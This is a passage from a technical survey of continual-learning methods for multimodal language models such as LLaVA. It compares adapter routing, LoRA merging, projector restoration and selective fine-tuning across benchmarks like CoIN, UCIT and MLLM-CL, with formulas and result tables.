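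Replay alone had almost no effect on language loss. The stored examples came only from the vision-language tasks, because the original text data of many language models are unavailable. Combining replay with mSGM worked best, but both models tested were very small by current standards, so the ranking could change at LLaVA's usual size of 7 billion parameters.

Earlier instruction tuning helped one family of models but not another. The base version of Pythia (1.4 billion parameters) lost 2.2 points of language accuracy, while the instruction-tuned version gained 1.2. The base version of LLaMA 2 (7 billion parameters) gained 1.8 points, but Vicuna, its instruction-tuned version, gained only 0.4. These mixed results are another reason to be careful with He and colleagues' claim about the value of earlier joint training.

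### What works after rebuilding

The general ideas behind many CLIP methods do carry over, as the results of He et al. show for replay. Merging a trained adapter into the weights also does not need a similarity matrix, and LoRA with merging was among the better approaches in Srivastava et al.'s task sequence. *LLaVA-c* (2025) also integrates new knowledge into LLaVA-1.5 in a separate step after training.

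BranchLoRA is probably the closest test of MoE-Adapters on a generative model. Apart from the shared $A$ matrix and the use of text in the selector, the two systems work similarly. In LLaVA, freezing experts raised final accuracy on CoIN from 40.0% to 42.2%, and separate routers raised it further to 44.2%. In CLIP, replacing a single router with one per task raised the Last score by about 16 points. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but separate routers seem to help less when other shared parts keep changing.

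*Continual Learning with Elastic Regularization and Synthetic Replay for Federated MLLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) adapts both EWC and synthetic replay to MiniCPM-V 2.6, a generative multimodal model. The method, FedCMM, is designed for federated training, in which several clients train on their own data and send only weight changes to a central server. It adds LoRA modules to the image encoder, the projector and the language model, and estimates the importance of weights separately in each.

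For replay, each FedCMM client trains a small generator that produces labeled visual-token and text vectors as direct inputs to the language model. This resembles CGIL's sampling of image vectors, but unlike CGIL, FedCMM keeps training the adapters around its generator. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the samples can become outdated over a long sequence.

FedCMM was tested on three successive groups of events from PHEME, a collection of social media posts about breaking news. Plain sequential training reached 68.4% final accuracy with backward transfer of −29.1. Ordinary EWC reached 78.6% and −16.8. FedCMM reached 86.3% and −8.7, with accuracy close to the 89.2% of joint training. Removing replay from FedCMM reduced performance more than removing EWC or the rule for combining the clients' updates. All the tasks were classification with few labels, so the experiments did not test open-ended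 answers.

The benefit of treating the modules separately is less certain. Liu and colleagues report 84.3% with one importance estimate for the whole model and 86.3% with separate estimates. But the published penalty gives the image encoder $V$, the language model $L$ and the projector $P$ the same overall weight, and in that case splitting the sum changes nothing:

$$\sum_{M\in\{V,L,P\}}\;\sum_{i\in M}F_i\left(w_i-w_i^*\right)^2=\sum_iF_i\left(w_i-w_i^*\right)^2$$

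The two-point gain must come from a detail missing from the equations, such as rescaling within each module, or from variation between runs. The paper also reports FedCMM without EWC at 83.7% in one comparison and 82.8% in another, which suggests that differences of about a point mean little.

Durrani and Durrani (2026), in *Lifelong Learning in Vision-Language Models*, also divide EWC by module, but they apply it to CLIP and give each module its own penalty weight. They add a term that keeps image-text similarities close to their earlier values, and removing it raised their measure of forgetting from 0.08 to 0.14. This term is the only part of their method that could not transfer to a generative model unchanged.

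Developers can also update the image encoder inside a generative model separately, but a CLIP method would not automatically keep it compatible with the rest of the model. Mod-X allows image and text vectors to rotate together, but LLaVA has no text encoder that could rotate too. If a rotation $Q$ turns the image features $Z_v$ into $QZ_v$, the visual tokens change from $WZ_v$ to $WQZ_v$, and the old tokens return only if the projector changes from $W$ to $WQ^{-1}$. Mod-X and ZSCL also constrain a single summary vector per image, whereas LLaVA uses a grid of features. A method like FPCD, which keeps the encoder's layer outputs for old images nearly constant, seems more suitable in principle. With Mod-X or ZSCL, a developer would have to constrain the grid features as well, or retrain the projector after each encoder update.

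## 2024 to 2026: separate adapters, routing and projector repair in generative models

Researchers have also tried to limit forgetting in LLaVA-style models with separate modules, as in MoE-Adapters for CLIP. In their survey, Guo and colleagues describe selecting the right module for each input as a key challenge for such methods.

### MoELoRA: several experts and one router

Chen and colleagues brought MoELoRA to LLaVA together with the CoIN benchmark. MoELoRA splits one LoRA module of rank $r$ into $N$ experts of rank $r/N$, so the number of trainable weights stays almost the same. A router, also called a gate, weights the experts:

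$$h=W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{N}g_j(x)\,B_jA_jx,\qquad g(x)=\text{softmax}(W_g\,x_{\text{first}})$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant and $x_{\text{first}}$ is the representation of the first token. Every expert contributes to every answer. If the router's scores for eight experts are 2, 1 and six zeros, the weights are 0.46, 0.17 and 0.06 for each of the other six, so the six least relevant experts together still have a weight of 0.37. Training on a new task therefore changes every expert and the router.

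The formula follows the description by Zhang and colleagues. Taken literally, it would give every image and question the same routing weights, because the router reads only the first token. That token is the same for every input, and in a language model like Vicuna it cannot use information from the tokens after it. The actual code may differ from the description.

Splitting the module helped on CoIN, but unevenly. The table gives exact accuracy at the end of the eight tasks, and backward transfer is the total change divided by eight.

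| Experts | Mean (%) | ScienceQA (%) | ImageNet (%) | Grounding (%) | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain LoRA) | 28.7 | 21.3 | 10.3 | 0.8 | −32.6 |
| 2 | 33.4 | 47.8 | 10.8 | 1.4 | −28.0 |
| 4 | 36.9 | 65.4 | 11.1 | 0.5 | −26.6 |
| 8 | 37.1 | 63.1 | 10.5 | 0.6 | −25.9 |

ScienceQA accounts for more than 60% of the gain from eight experts, and plain LoRA's losses on that task came mostly from forgetting the answer format. ImageNet and grounding did not benefit. In a test with 40% of the training data, EWC finished slightly ahead of MoELoRA, with a mean of 36.7% against 35.9%. But MoELoRA learned new tasks better, and scored 25.6% on grounding just after training on it, compared with 8.7% for EWC.

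### BranchLoRA: one shared matrix and frozen experts

Zhang and colleagues trained MoELoRA on four CoIN tasks in sequence and plotted the experts' matrices in two dimensions. The $A$ matrices from different tasks overlapped, while the $B$ matrices formed separate groups. They concluded that $A$ captures what the tasks share and that storing eight copies of it is wasteful. The overlap could also mean that $A$ barely changed during training, since $B$ starts at zero and $A$ therefore receives no gradient in the first update.

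BranchLoRA shares a single $A$ matrix among its experts and uses only the two experts with the highest router scores. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, eight experts of rank 16 need 1.05 million weights with separate $A$ matrices and 0.59 million with a shared one. Across the whole model, trainable parameters fell from 350 million to 222 million, and the time per training batch fell from 62 to 51 milliseconds.

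On CoIN, sharing $A$ raised mean final accuracy from 37.1% to 38.2%, and using only two experts raised it to 40.0%. Frozen experts and separate routers added further gains. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, BranchLoRA reached 49.3% and MoELoRA 42.5%. ImageNet accuracy in this larger model still fell from 98.3% just after training to 29.5% at the end.

The pool of experts also has a fixed size. If each task freezes two new experts, all eight are frozen after four tasks. Later tasks can then train only their router, the projector and the shared $A$, and changing $A$ disturbs the earlier tasks.

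### HiDe-LLaVA: merge the lower layers, select in the top one

Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HiDe-LLaVA*, asked which layers need separate modules at all. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on six datasets and compared the outputs of corresponding layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between two sets of features. In its common linear form,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

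where $X$ and $Y$ each have one row per input and columns with a mean of zero, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 when the two sets are identical up to rotation and scale. Similarity was high in most layers and fell clearly in the last one, even for tasks as different as questions about abstract diagrams (IconQA) and captions for Flickr30K photographs.

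CKA ignores rotations, but a rotated input can cause errors in the next layer, so high CKA similarity doesn't show that two tasks can share a layer. A second experiment tested sharing more directly, with one LoRA module trained on ImageNet-R and another on CLEVR-Math, a set of arithmetic questions about rendered objects. Merging all 32 layers of the two modules caused less forgetting than sequential training, but each task lost some accuracy. Merging only layers 1 to 31 and using the correct module in layer 32 worked better, but accuracy fell when layer 32 used the wrong module.

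HiDe-LLaVA applies this design to longer sequences. It trains a LoRA module for each task, adds up the modules in the lower 31 layers, and keeps them separate in the top layer. For each task it stores two anchors, the average CLIP vector of the task's images and the average CLIP vector of its instructions. At test time it compares the input with these anchors and weights each top-layer module by how similar the input is to that module's task.

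Guo and colleagues also introduced a benchmark, UCIT, because CoIN includes datasets from LLaVA's original training. UCIT has six tasks: ImageNet-R, ArxivQA (questions about figures in scientific papers), VizWiz captions, IconQA, CLEVR-Math and Flickr30K captions. HiDe-LLaVA finished with a mean score of 64.2, compared with 52.1 for MoELoRA and 74.8 for joint training.

### One photograph, two requests

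We can use HiDe-LLaVA's anchors to quantify the earlier example of one street scene with two requests. Suppose a model has learned captioning and grounding, both from everyday photographs, and a user asks first for a caption and then for the coordinates of a bus.

For task $c$, let $s_c^{\text{img}}$ and $s_c^{\text{txt}}$ be the input's cosine similarities to the image and text anchors. HiDe-LLaVA averages them and converts the averages into weights:

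$$w_c=\frac{e^{\bar s_c/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{\bar s_k/0.1}},\qquad \bar s_c=\tfrac12 s_c^{\text{img}}+\tfrac12 s_c^{\text{txt}}$$

The similarities below are invented.

| Request | Module | Image similarity | Text similarity | Average | Weight | Weight from image alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | Captioning | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Caption | Grounding | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
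| Coordinates | Captioning | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Coordinates | Grounding | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.55 |

When routing uses only the image, both requests get the same blend of adapters, and a router that picked the best match would choose the grounding adapter for both. Adding the instruction clearly separates the two requests.

ModalPrompt (Zeng and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle to prompts instead of LoRA modules. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the model keeps a pool of prompts and uses both image and text features to choose among them.

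### MR-LoRA: the model as its own router

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-CL*, considered similarity to stored averages too crude for complex inputs. Their method, MR-LoRA, has the multimodal model itself choose the expert module. After each task, it trains a separate router LoRA on 20 stored image-question pairs per task, without the answers. The model is given a one-sentence description of each expert and the user's question, and outputs the letter of the most suitable expert. It then runs again with that expert to answer the question.

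Each expert starts from fresh LoRA weights because Zhao and colleagues found that the model learned a new task less well when it continued from the previous task's weights. This problem is largely separate from forgetting. For example, a model that had just learned driving scenes did poorly on science questions, and longer training only partly closed the gap.

The paper's benchmark, also called MLLM-CL, has two parts. In the first, the model learns five subjects in turn: remote sensing, medicine, autonomous driving, science and finance. The second covers four abilities: reading text, mathematics and logic, visual perception, and operating screen interfaces. In this part, the test data come from different datasets than the training data, so a router has to identify the type of task from unfamiliar examples.

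### Routing each token, at two model sizes

MR-LoRA runs the model twice for every question and keeps examples from old tasks. Mohta, Ak and colleagues (2025), in *Routing-Based Continual Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models*, avoided both. They first train a LoRA module for a task and freeze it. They then train a routing vector $v_i$ on the same data for another 100 updates, using it to switch the module on or off for each token $u$:

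$$h=W_0u+\sigma(v_i^{\top}u)\,B_iA_iu$$

At test time, each layer computes $v_j^{\top}u$ for every stored module and applies the module with the highest score, so different words in one answer can use different modules. Training does not ensure that the scores of different vectors are comparable, because each vector is trained only on its own task. The selection still worked well in the experiments.

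The researchers trained two sizes of InternVL2 on four tasks in turn: captions, visual entailment (whether a picture supports a statement), hateful memes and film genres. The table gives accuracy on two of these tasks and on DocVQA, a document-reading test not included in the training.

| Accuracy (%), 2B / 8B parameters | Entailment | Hateful memes | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.9 / 70.2 | 60.2 / 65.4 | 84.7 / 89.7 |
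| Sequential fine-tuning | 61.0 / 65.4 | 49.7 / 52.1 | 70.0 / 74.3 |
| MR-LoRA | 80.0 / 81.0 | 69.1 / 73.4 | – |
| Token routing | 80.3 / 83.3 | 71.2 / 76.8 | 84.3 / 89.3 |
| Joint training | 83.6 / 84.7 | 73.9 / 78.3 | 77.9 / 86.5 |

Token routing came closer to joint training in the larger model. The difference fell from 3.3 to 1.4 points on entailment and from 2.7 to 1.5 on memes, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

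Training on the four tasks took 10.6 GPU hours with token routing and 28.7 with joint training. Joint training takes longer because the developer has to start again with all the data collected so far whenever a task arrives. With $N$ tasks of equal size, this means $N(N+1)/2$ units of training instead of $N$, which is 2.5 times as much for four tasks and 5.5 times as much for ten. Token routing would save no time for a developer who updates the model only once, after collecting all the data.

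Mohta and colleagues also compared methods on the five subjects of MLLM-CL, using LLaVA. Mean final accuracy was 69.7% for token routing and 69.6% for MR-LoRA, compared with 55.3% for HiDe-LLaVA, 54.8% for MoELoRA and 53.9% for ModalPrompt. A reference labelled "Oracle", which probably uses the correct module for every input, scored 69.8%, so the two leading routers made almost no mistakes that lowered accuracy. The subjects are easy to tell apart because satellite images, stock charts and tissue samples look very different.

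### CRAM: separate the formats, share the visual skills

Giving each task its own module prevents interference but also stops tasks from sharing what they have in common. *CRAM* (2026) looks for a rule for deciding what to separate. It found that learning to answer with an option's letter helped the model answer with the option's text, but training on text answers badly disrupted letter answers.

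For visual skills, the paper reports Flickr30K captioning scores during training on VizWiz captions. The score settled above its starting level but below the level reached by training directly on Flickr30K, which the paper presents as evidence that visual skills partly transfer. However, both tasks are captioning, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format.

CRAM first groups tasks by instruction. A frozen CLIP text encoder turns each instruction into a vector. If its similarity to the closest group exceeds its similarity to the second closest by more than 0.1, the instruction joins the closest group. Otherwise it starts a new one. Within a group, CRAM chooses experts by the image. Each expert has a centre $c_k$ in the space of image features, and its weight falls with distance:

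$$\rho_k=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\xi-c_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad w_k=\frac{\rho_k}{\sum_j\rho_j}$$

where $\xi$ is the average feature vector of the image. In the example of the street scene, the instruction would send the two requests to different groups before the image played any part.

The method also tries to add only as many parameters as a task needs. It trains a temporary LoRA of rank 48 for the first 5% of the updates and splits the resulting change into separate directions. For each direction $v$, it computes how much lies outside the space that the group's existing experts already use:

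$$a=\frac{\lVert(I-QQ^{\top})v\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The columns of $Q$ span the existing directions. CRAM keeps $v$ only if $a$ exceeds 0.99, so at most about 2% of $v$'s squared length can overlap with them. Despite the high threshold, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would pass, because only about 1% of its squared length would overlap with 40 stored directions. A separate threshold removes directions in which the weights barely changed.

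On UCIT, a MoELoRA baseline with the same average rank reached 53.3%. Grouping by instruction raised this to 66.4%, adaptive rank to 68.9%, and routing by image centres, with a penalty against relearning old directions, to 74.7%. The large gain from grouping by instruction supports separating formats. Replacing distance with cosine similarity in the image routing cut the final score to 55.3%, so the result also depends heavily on the router's similarity measure.

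### Restoring the projector or the LoRA module

All these methods concentrate on the language model. HiDe-LLaVA and BranchLoRA keep training a single projector from task to task, and He and colleagues had already found that training only the connecting module can cause severe forgetting. Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *The Projector Forgets Too*, measured the projector's share of the loss when the language model changes too. (A different Gao led the work on ConDU.)

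They trained LLaVA-1.5 on UCIT's six tasks in sequence and saved the projector and the LoRA module after each one. For every task, they then put one or both of its saved parts back into the final model. The table gives the mean score over all six tasks.

| | Final LoRA module | Task's own LoRA module |
|---|---|---|
| Final projector | 60.9 | 74.0 |
| Task's own projector | 69.2 | 77.7 |

Restoring the LoRA module recovered 13.1 points, and restoring the projector recovered 8.3. Even with the right LoRA module in place, using the final projector instead of the restored one lowered the score by 3.7 points. A system that selects language modules perfectly but keeps training one projector would therefore still forget. The relative effect of the two parts varies by task. On CLEVR-Math, restoring only the projector raised accuracy from 54.9% to 74.7%, close to the 78.3% reached with both parts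 restored.

The experiment does not establish that the final projector has lost visual information. Each task's projector and LoRA module were trained together, so replacing either one creates a mismatch. By the end of training, the projector's output for images from the first tasks had changed only moderately, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the original output. The projector and LoRA module may each still work but no longer be compatible, as with cross-modal drift in CLIP.

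### JoMe: blending projectors and merging LoRA modules

JoMe (Joint Merging), a method from Gao and colleagues, keeps every task's projector and blends their outputs for each image, but permanently merges the LoRA modules into one update. Neither step needs further gradient training.

To choose among projectors, JoMe stores one visual prototype per task, the average of the image encoder's summary vectors. For a new image with summary vector $z$, it computes

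$$w_i=\frac{e^{\cos(z,\mu_i)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(z,\mu_j)/0.1}},\qquad H_v=\sum_i w_i\,P_i(Z_v)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the prototype of task $i$, $P_i$ is its projector, $Z_v$ is the grid of image features and $H_v$ holds the visual tokens that go to the language model. With the correct LoRA module for each task, blended projectors scored 77.0 on UCIT, against 77.7 with the correct projector, so choosing by similarity cost less than a point.

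For the LoRA modules, let $\tau_i$ be the weight change that task $i$ wants in a layer, and let $X_i$ hold the layer's inputs for that task. JoMe looks for the single change $\tau$ that comes closest to reproducing every task's outputs:

$$\min_{\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lVert X_i(\tau-\tau_i)\rVert_F^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives an exact solution, an average of the changes weighted by how strongly each task uses each input direction. JoMe can update it without old data by storing only the running sum $H_t=\sum_i X_i^{\top}X_i$:

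$$\tau_t^{*}=\tau_{t-1}^{*}+H_t^{-1}X_t^{\top}X_t\left(\tau_t-\tau_{t-1}^{*}\right)$$

Suppose a layer has a single input feature. Its squared values sum to 4 in the first task and 1 in the second, and the tasks' separate changes are 0.5 and −0.5. The merged change is $0.5+\frac15(-0.5-0.5)=0.3$, which is closer to the change for the task that uses the feature more. If the tasks used different features, the merged update would preserve both changes exactly. The stored sum resembles the one in FPCD, which uses it to restrict training rather than to merge finished modules.

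The mathematical guarantee is narrower than the method. It applies layer by layer, for fixed inputs, although merging one layer changes the inputs of the next. JoMe also multiplies the merged change by 3 before adding it to the model, because merging weakens the updates, and the result then no longer minimises the original error. (Part of the factor may stand in for LoRA's usual scaling constant, which the equations omit.)

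On UCIT, blending projectors alone raised the final score from 60.9 to 68.7, merging LoRA modules alone raised it to 70.9, and doing both raised it to 74.5. Average forgetting fell from 17.4 points to 0.4. Blending projectors also raised the scores of O-LoRA, HiDe-LLaVA and RegLoRA, the weight penalty from SEFE, by three to four points.

JoMe's exact merging did better than simpler formulas, the best of which scored 71.1 with the same blended projectors. JoMe's lead over that formula comes entirely from ArxivQA and VizWiz captions. On CLEVR-Math, the simpler formula scored almost six points higher.

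Prototypes made from images, instructions or both gave nearly the same scores, between 74.4 and 74.6. Gao and colleagues chose images because this avoids running a text encoder. But no two tasks in UCIT require different outputs for the same kind of photograph. JoMe would give the caption and coordinate requests in the example identical visual tokens, and the merged language model would have to use the instruction to distinguish them. CoIN would test this choice better because its grounding and VQAv2 tasks share photographs.

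### Comparing the methods

Gao and colleagues ran all their comparisons in MCITlib, a 2025 library for continual instruction tuning. The shared code makes the scores easier to compare, although one of the methods tested was their own. The table gives mean final scores on UCIT and on the five subjects of MLLM-CL. KeepLoRA, a 2026 method that restricts LoRA's updates, was the strongest competing method.

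| Method | UCIT, LLaVA-1.5-7B | UCIT, InternVL-Chat-7B | Five subjects, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Five subjects, InternVL-Chat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9 | 65.9 | 57.3 | 60.1 |
| MoELoRA | 59.8 | 64.8 | 57.4 | 60.5 |
| ModalPrompt | 52.5 | 49.0 | 42.4 | 40.1 |
| HiDe-LLaVA | 65.9 | 69.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 |
| RegLoRA | 65.2 | 68.2 | 59.9 | 62.8 |
| KeepLoRA | 69.1 | 70.6 | 61.8 | 63.3 |
| JoMe | 74.5 | 72.4 | 65.0 | 66.4 |

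JoMe leads in all four columns by 1.7 to 5.4 points. MoELoRA beat plain LoRA by more than eight points in CoIN but scores about the same as plain LoRA here. HiDe-LLaVA does well on UCIT, the benchmark its developers built, but falls below plain LoRA on the five subjects with LLaVA. ModalPrompt forgot almost nothing on UCIT but also learned little.

UCIT scores for the same method and base model differ between papers, as they do on CoIN. The next table lists final UCIT scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B from three papers.

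| Method | In *HiDe-LLaVA* | In *CRAM* | In *The Projector Forgets Too* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 48.1 | 37.9 | 60.9 |
| MoELoRA | 52.1 | 60.8 | 59.8 |
| HiDe-LLaVA | 64.2 | 60.1 | 65.9 |
| ModalPrompt | – | 67.9 | 52.5 |

Plain LoRA's scores vary by 23 points, more than the gap between most competing methods. The ranking of methods also changes, with ModalPrompt beating HiDe-LLaVA by eight points in one paper and losing to it by 13 in another. CRAM's 74.7 and JoMe's 74.5 come from separate comparisons, so they do not show which method is better. *CRAM* reports a lead of 1.7 points over its closest rival, SAME, and, on the ten-task sequence TriGap, a lead of 1.3 points over DISCO.

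### Growing systems and unfamiliar inputs

Separate modules take up more memory as they accumulate. Mohta and colleagues acknowledge that their system has to hold all its LoRA modules in memory at once, because any token may be routed to any of them. They suggest loading modules from ordinary memory when an input seems to require them, but they have not tested this. Adding an unrelated module, trained on charts, changed their scores by less than half a point, so the larger pool did not disrupt routing at that scale.

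JoMe's merged LoRA update stays the same size as tasks are added, but JoMe stores a new projector for each task. In LLaVA-1.5, each projector has about 21 million weights, or 42 MB at two bytes each. The running sums also take a large, fixed amount of storage, since a layer with 4,096 inputs needs a matrix of 16.8 million numbers. A compressed version of JoMe cuts this storage to a twenty-seventh and scored slightly higher in three of the four comparisons above. CRAM grows more slowly when a new task resembles old ones, but its published tests do not include sequences much longer than ten tasks.

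Errors in routing are harder to assess, because most benchmarks use the same instruction templates in training and testing. In a test with four rewordings of each UCIT instruction, CRAM's router still chose the same group 99.98% of the time, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. But the reworded instructions still specified the required answer format, which users often leave out.

MoE-Adapters could send an unfamiliar image to the original CLIP, but the routers for generative models have no such option for inputs that belong to no learned task. HiDe-LLaVA's weights always add up to one and depend only on differences in similarity, so an input with average similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 to two tasks gets the same weights, 0.73 and 0.27, as an input with similarities of 0.2 and 0.1. MR-LoRA's prompt offers only the experts' letters as answers, with no option to use none. Token routing always applies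 one module at full strength.

Token routing still kept DocVQA accuracy within half a point of the original model's, though this may be due more to the modules than to the router. In the 8-billion-parameter model, three of the four modules lowered DocVQA accuracy by at most 0.3 points when used alone, while the one trained on memes lowered it by 5.7. In the smaller model, accuracy on film genres fell from 46.6% to 45.3% when the system had modules for captions, entailment and memes but none for films.

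After the model was trained on UCIT with CRAM, its average score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, rose by 1.5 points to 35.3%, although its humanities score fell by 1.1 points. Many MMMU questions are multiple choice, like those in ArxivQA, so practice with that answer format may account for part of the gain.

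## 2025 to 2026: limiting how far new training shifts a generative model's outputs

Developers can keep a single model, without adding modules, and limit how far new training shifts its token probabilities. Some researchers do this by restricting which weights may change. Others let the model learn from its own answers, which tends to keep it closer to its starting point.

### Training only part of the language model

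In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, a successor to LLaVA, on five skills in sequence: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in photographs and telling the time from clocks. The datasets contain about 108,000 examples in total. After the fifth skill, they tested the model on eight held-out benchmarks covering charts, documents, diagrams, science questions and general visual questions.

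Each layer of the language model has two main parts. In self-attention, four projection matrices control what each token takes in from the others. A feed-forward network then processes every token separately, using three matrices:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\left(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate and up matrices determine how strongly each of several thousand features responds to the token. The down matrix turns those responses into a change in the token's representation, which changes the probabilities of the next word.

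Zhu and colleagues propose training either only the self-attention projections or only the gate and up matrices of the feed-forward layers. They drew on earlier studies of transformers, which suggest that attention mainly moves information between tokens while feed-forward layers push the output towards particular words. The second option freezes the down matrix, so each feature still pushes the output towards the same words, and training affects only when the feature activates.

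The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over three task orders. The original model scored 43.9 on the five skills and 76.4 on the held-out benchmarks.

| Part trained | Gain on each new skill | Later change on earlier skills | Net gain on all five skills | Change on held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 | −25.9 | +9.2 | −27.4 |
| Image encoder | +9.6 | −12.7 | −0.5 | −10.8 |
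| Projector | +2.3 | −0.8 | +1.7 | −1.3 |
| Language model | +31.8 | −23.5 | +13.0 | −23.3 |
| Feed-forward layers | +31.1 | −19.5 | +15.5 | −15.7 |
| Self-attention projections | +24.9 | −2.3 | +23.1 | −0.6 |
| Gate and up matrices | +30.5 | −4.2 | +27.1 | −2.1 |

Training the self-attention projections kept 78% of the gain from training the whole language model and avoided nearly all of the held-out loss. Training the gate and up matrices kept 96% of the gain, with a slightly larger held-out loss. The number of trained weights cannot fully explain the differences in held-out loss, because the gate and up matrices hold two thirds of the feed-forward weights, but training them caused less than a seventh of the loss from training all three feed-forward matrices.

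The recipes also worked on two other model families, though less evenly. On Qwen2.5-VL, training the self-attention projections gained almost as much as training the whole language model (16.1 points against 16.8), and it raised the held-out score by 0.6 points, whereas training the whole language model lowered it by 24.6. LLaVA-NeXT forgot more with both recipes. Its held-out score fell by 7.7 points after self-attention training and 8.7 after training the gate and up matrices, compared with 35.9 after training the whole language model.

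### Number words in ordinary captions

Zhu and colleagues suspected that much of the forgetting was a bias towards the answers of the latest task. To measure it, they trained models on counting and had them caption ordinary photographs at intervals. At each position in a caption $\hat y$, they recorded the highest probability that the model gave to any token in a set $C$ of digits and number words. They then averaged over positions and over a set $B$ of images:

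$$\text{NTB}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{X_v\in B}\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|\hat y|}\max_{w\in C}\,p\left(w\mid X_v,\hat y_{<j}\right)$$

If the highest probabilities at the four positions of a short caption are 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.04, its number-token bias is 0.02.

Training the whole language model or all the feed-forward matrices sharply raised the bias and lowered the held-out scores. One model with retrained feed-forward layers captioned a picture "There are 2 photos in the photo". Training self-attention left both the bias and the scores near their original levels. Across methods and training steps, the rank correlation between bias and forgetting was 0.84.

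Two further results support the explanation that the bias caused the forgetting, which the correlation alone does not show. First, when Zhu and colleagues trained the feed-forward layers with LwF, which penalises changes in the output probabilities, the bias barely rose and the held-out scores did not drop much. Second, held-out scores that had dropped after counting partly recovered when the model learned another skill, without any old data. Medical questions are unlikely to teach a model to read charts again, so some of the lost ability must still have been there, as with the answer formats that models lost and regained in CoIN. The recovery was only partial, and the measure covers only numbers, so the other four skills would each need a separate test.

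The two recipes matched or beat LwF, LoRA, a mixture of experts and WiSE-FT. The comparison with LoRA is weak because Zhu and colleagues attached LoRA only to the feed-forward layers, where their results show the most drift.

### Scoring individual weights without old data

Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *Model-Dowser*, choose the weights to freeze one by one. For the weight $W_{ij}$ that connects input $j$ of a layer to its output $i$, the importance score is

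$$S_{ij}=\lVert J_i\rVert\cdot|W_{ij}|\cdot|h_j|$$

where $h_j$ is the size of the input and $J_i$ measures how strongly the model's final output responds to a change at output $i$. In each layer, Model-Dowser freezes the weights with the highest scores and trains the rest.

Unlike EWC, Model-Dowser needs no examples from earlier tasks. The original model generates prompts from random tokens, and the method averages the scores over those prompts. Computing $J_i$ directly would take a separate backward pass for each output value, so the method multiplies the outputs by random signs and differentiates their sum. Suppose two outputs respond with strengths 3 and 4. Equal signs give $(3+4)^2=49$ and opposite signs give $(3-4)^2=1$. The average is 25, the square of the true length, 5.

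One weakness of Model-Dowser's score is that it uses a weight's current size in place of the amount the weight changes, although the output shift depends on that change in the paper's own approximation. With $\lVert J_i\rVert=3$ and $h_j=2$, a weight of 0.5 scores 3 and a weight of 0.01 scores 0.06, yet changing either by 0.1 shifts the output by 0.6. Small weights therefore remain free to change even where the output is sensitive to them.

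Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and NVILA-Lite on captioning, classification and question-answering datasets. They report that Model-Dowser balanced new and old abilities better than earlier methods. Methods that merge the old and new weights after training did much worse once training reached the earlier layers of the language model, while Model-Dowser remained stable. These experiments adapt a model to one new task, so they do not show how the scores hold up over a long sequence of tasks.

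Merging can also treat each weight differently, whereas WiSE-FT uses one proportion for all of them. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Mixing for MLLM Adaptation*, calculate how far each weight should return to its original value:

$$r_i=\frac{\alpha\,c_i^{\text{old}}}{\alpha\,c_i^{\text{old}}+c_i^{\text{new}}}$$

The curvatures $c_i^{\text{old}}$ and $c_i^{\text{new}}$ measure how sharply the loss on the old and new tasks rises when the weight moves, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method favors old abilities. With $\alpha=1$, an old-task curvature of 3 and a new-task curvature of 1, the weight moves three quarters of the way back to its original value. Unlike Model-Dowser, this method needs a sample of data from the original tasks.

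### Replacing the missing gradients

If a model trained on old and new tasks together, each update would add up the gradients of both. In sequential training the old gradients are missing. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning with Dynamic Gradient Guidance*, approximate them from the weights alone. (A different Li led the work on STABLE.) If $\theta^{*}$ holds the weights at the end of the previous task, $\theta$ the current weights and $g$ the gradient of the new task, the substitute for the old gradient is

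$$\hat g=\left(\theta-\theta^{*}\right)\cdot\min\left(1,\;\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert\theta-\theta^{*}\rVert}\right)$$

Training moves weights against the gradient, so adding $\hat g$ to the gradient pulls them back towards $\theta^{*}$. If two weights have moved by 3 and 4 from $\theta^{*}$, a distance of 5, and the new gradient has length 1, then $\hat g$ is (0.6, 0.8).

Without the cap, $\hat g$ is the gradient of the equal-weight penalty that Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested. The cap is new, as is a random switch that applies $\hat g$ in only 5% to 20% of updates. On UCIT, the benchmark of six dissimilar tasks, final accuracy fell from 73.8% to 65.2% without the cap, and to 59.0% with $\hat g$ applied at every update.

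The full method also replays stored examples. The table shows results for LLaVA on UCIT and on ten question types from VQAv2.

| Final accuracy (%) | VQAv2 | UCIT |
|---|---|---|
| Best rival method | 63.6 (SEFE) | 69.7 (DISCO) |
| Replay only | 57.7 (1,000 examples per task) | 57.1 (500 per task) |
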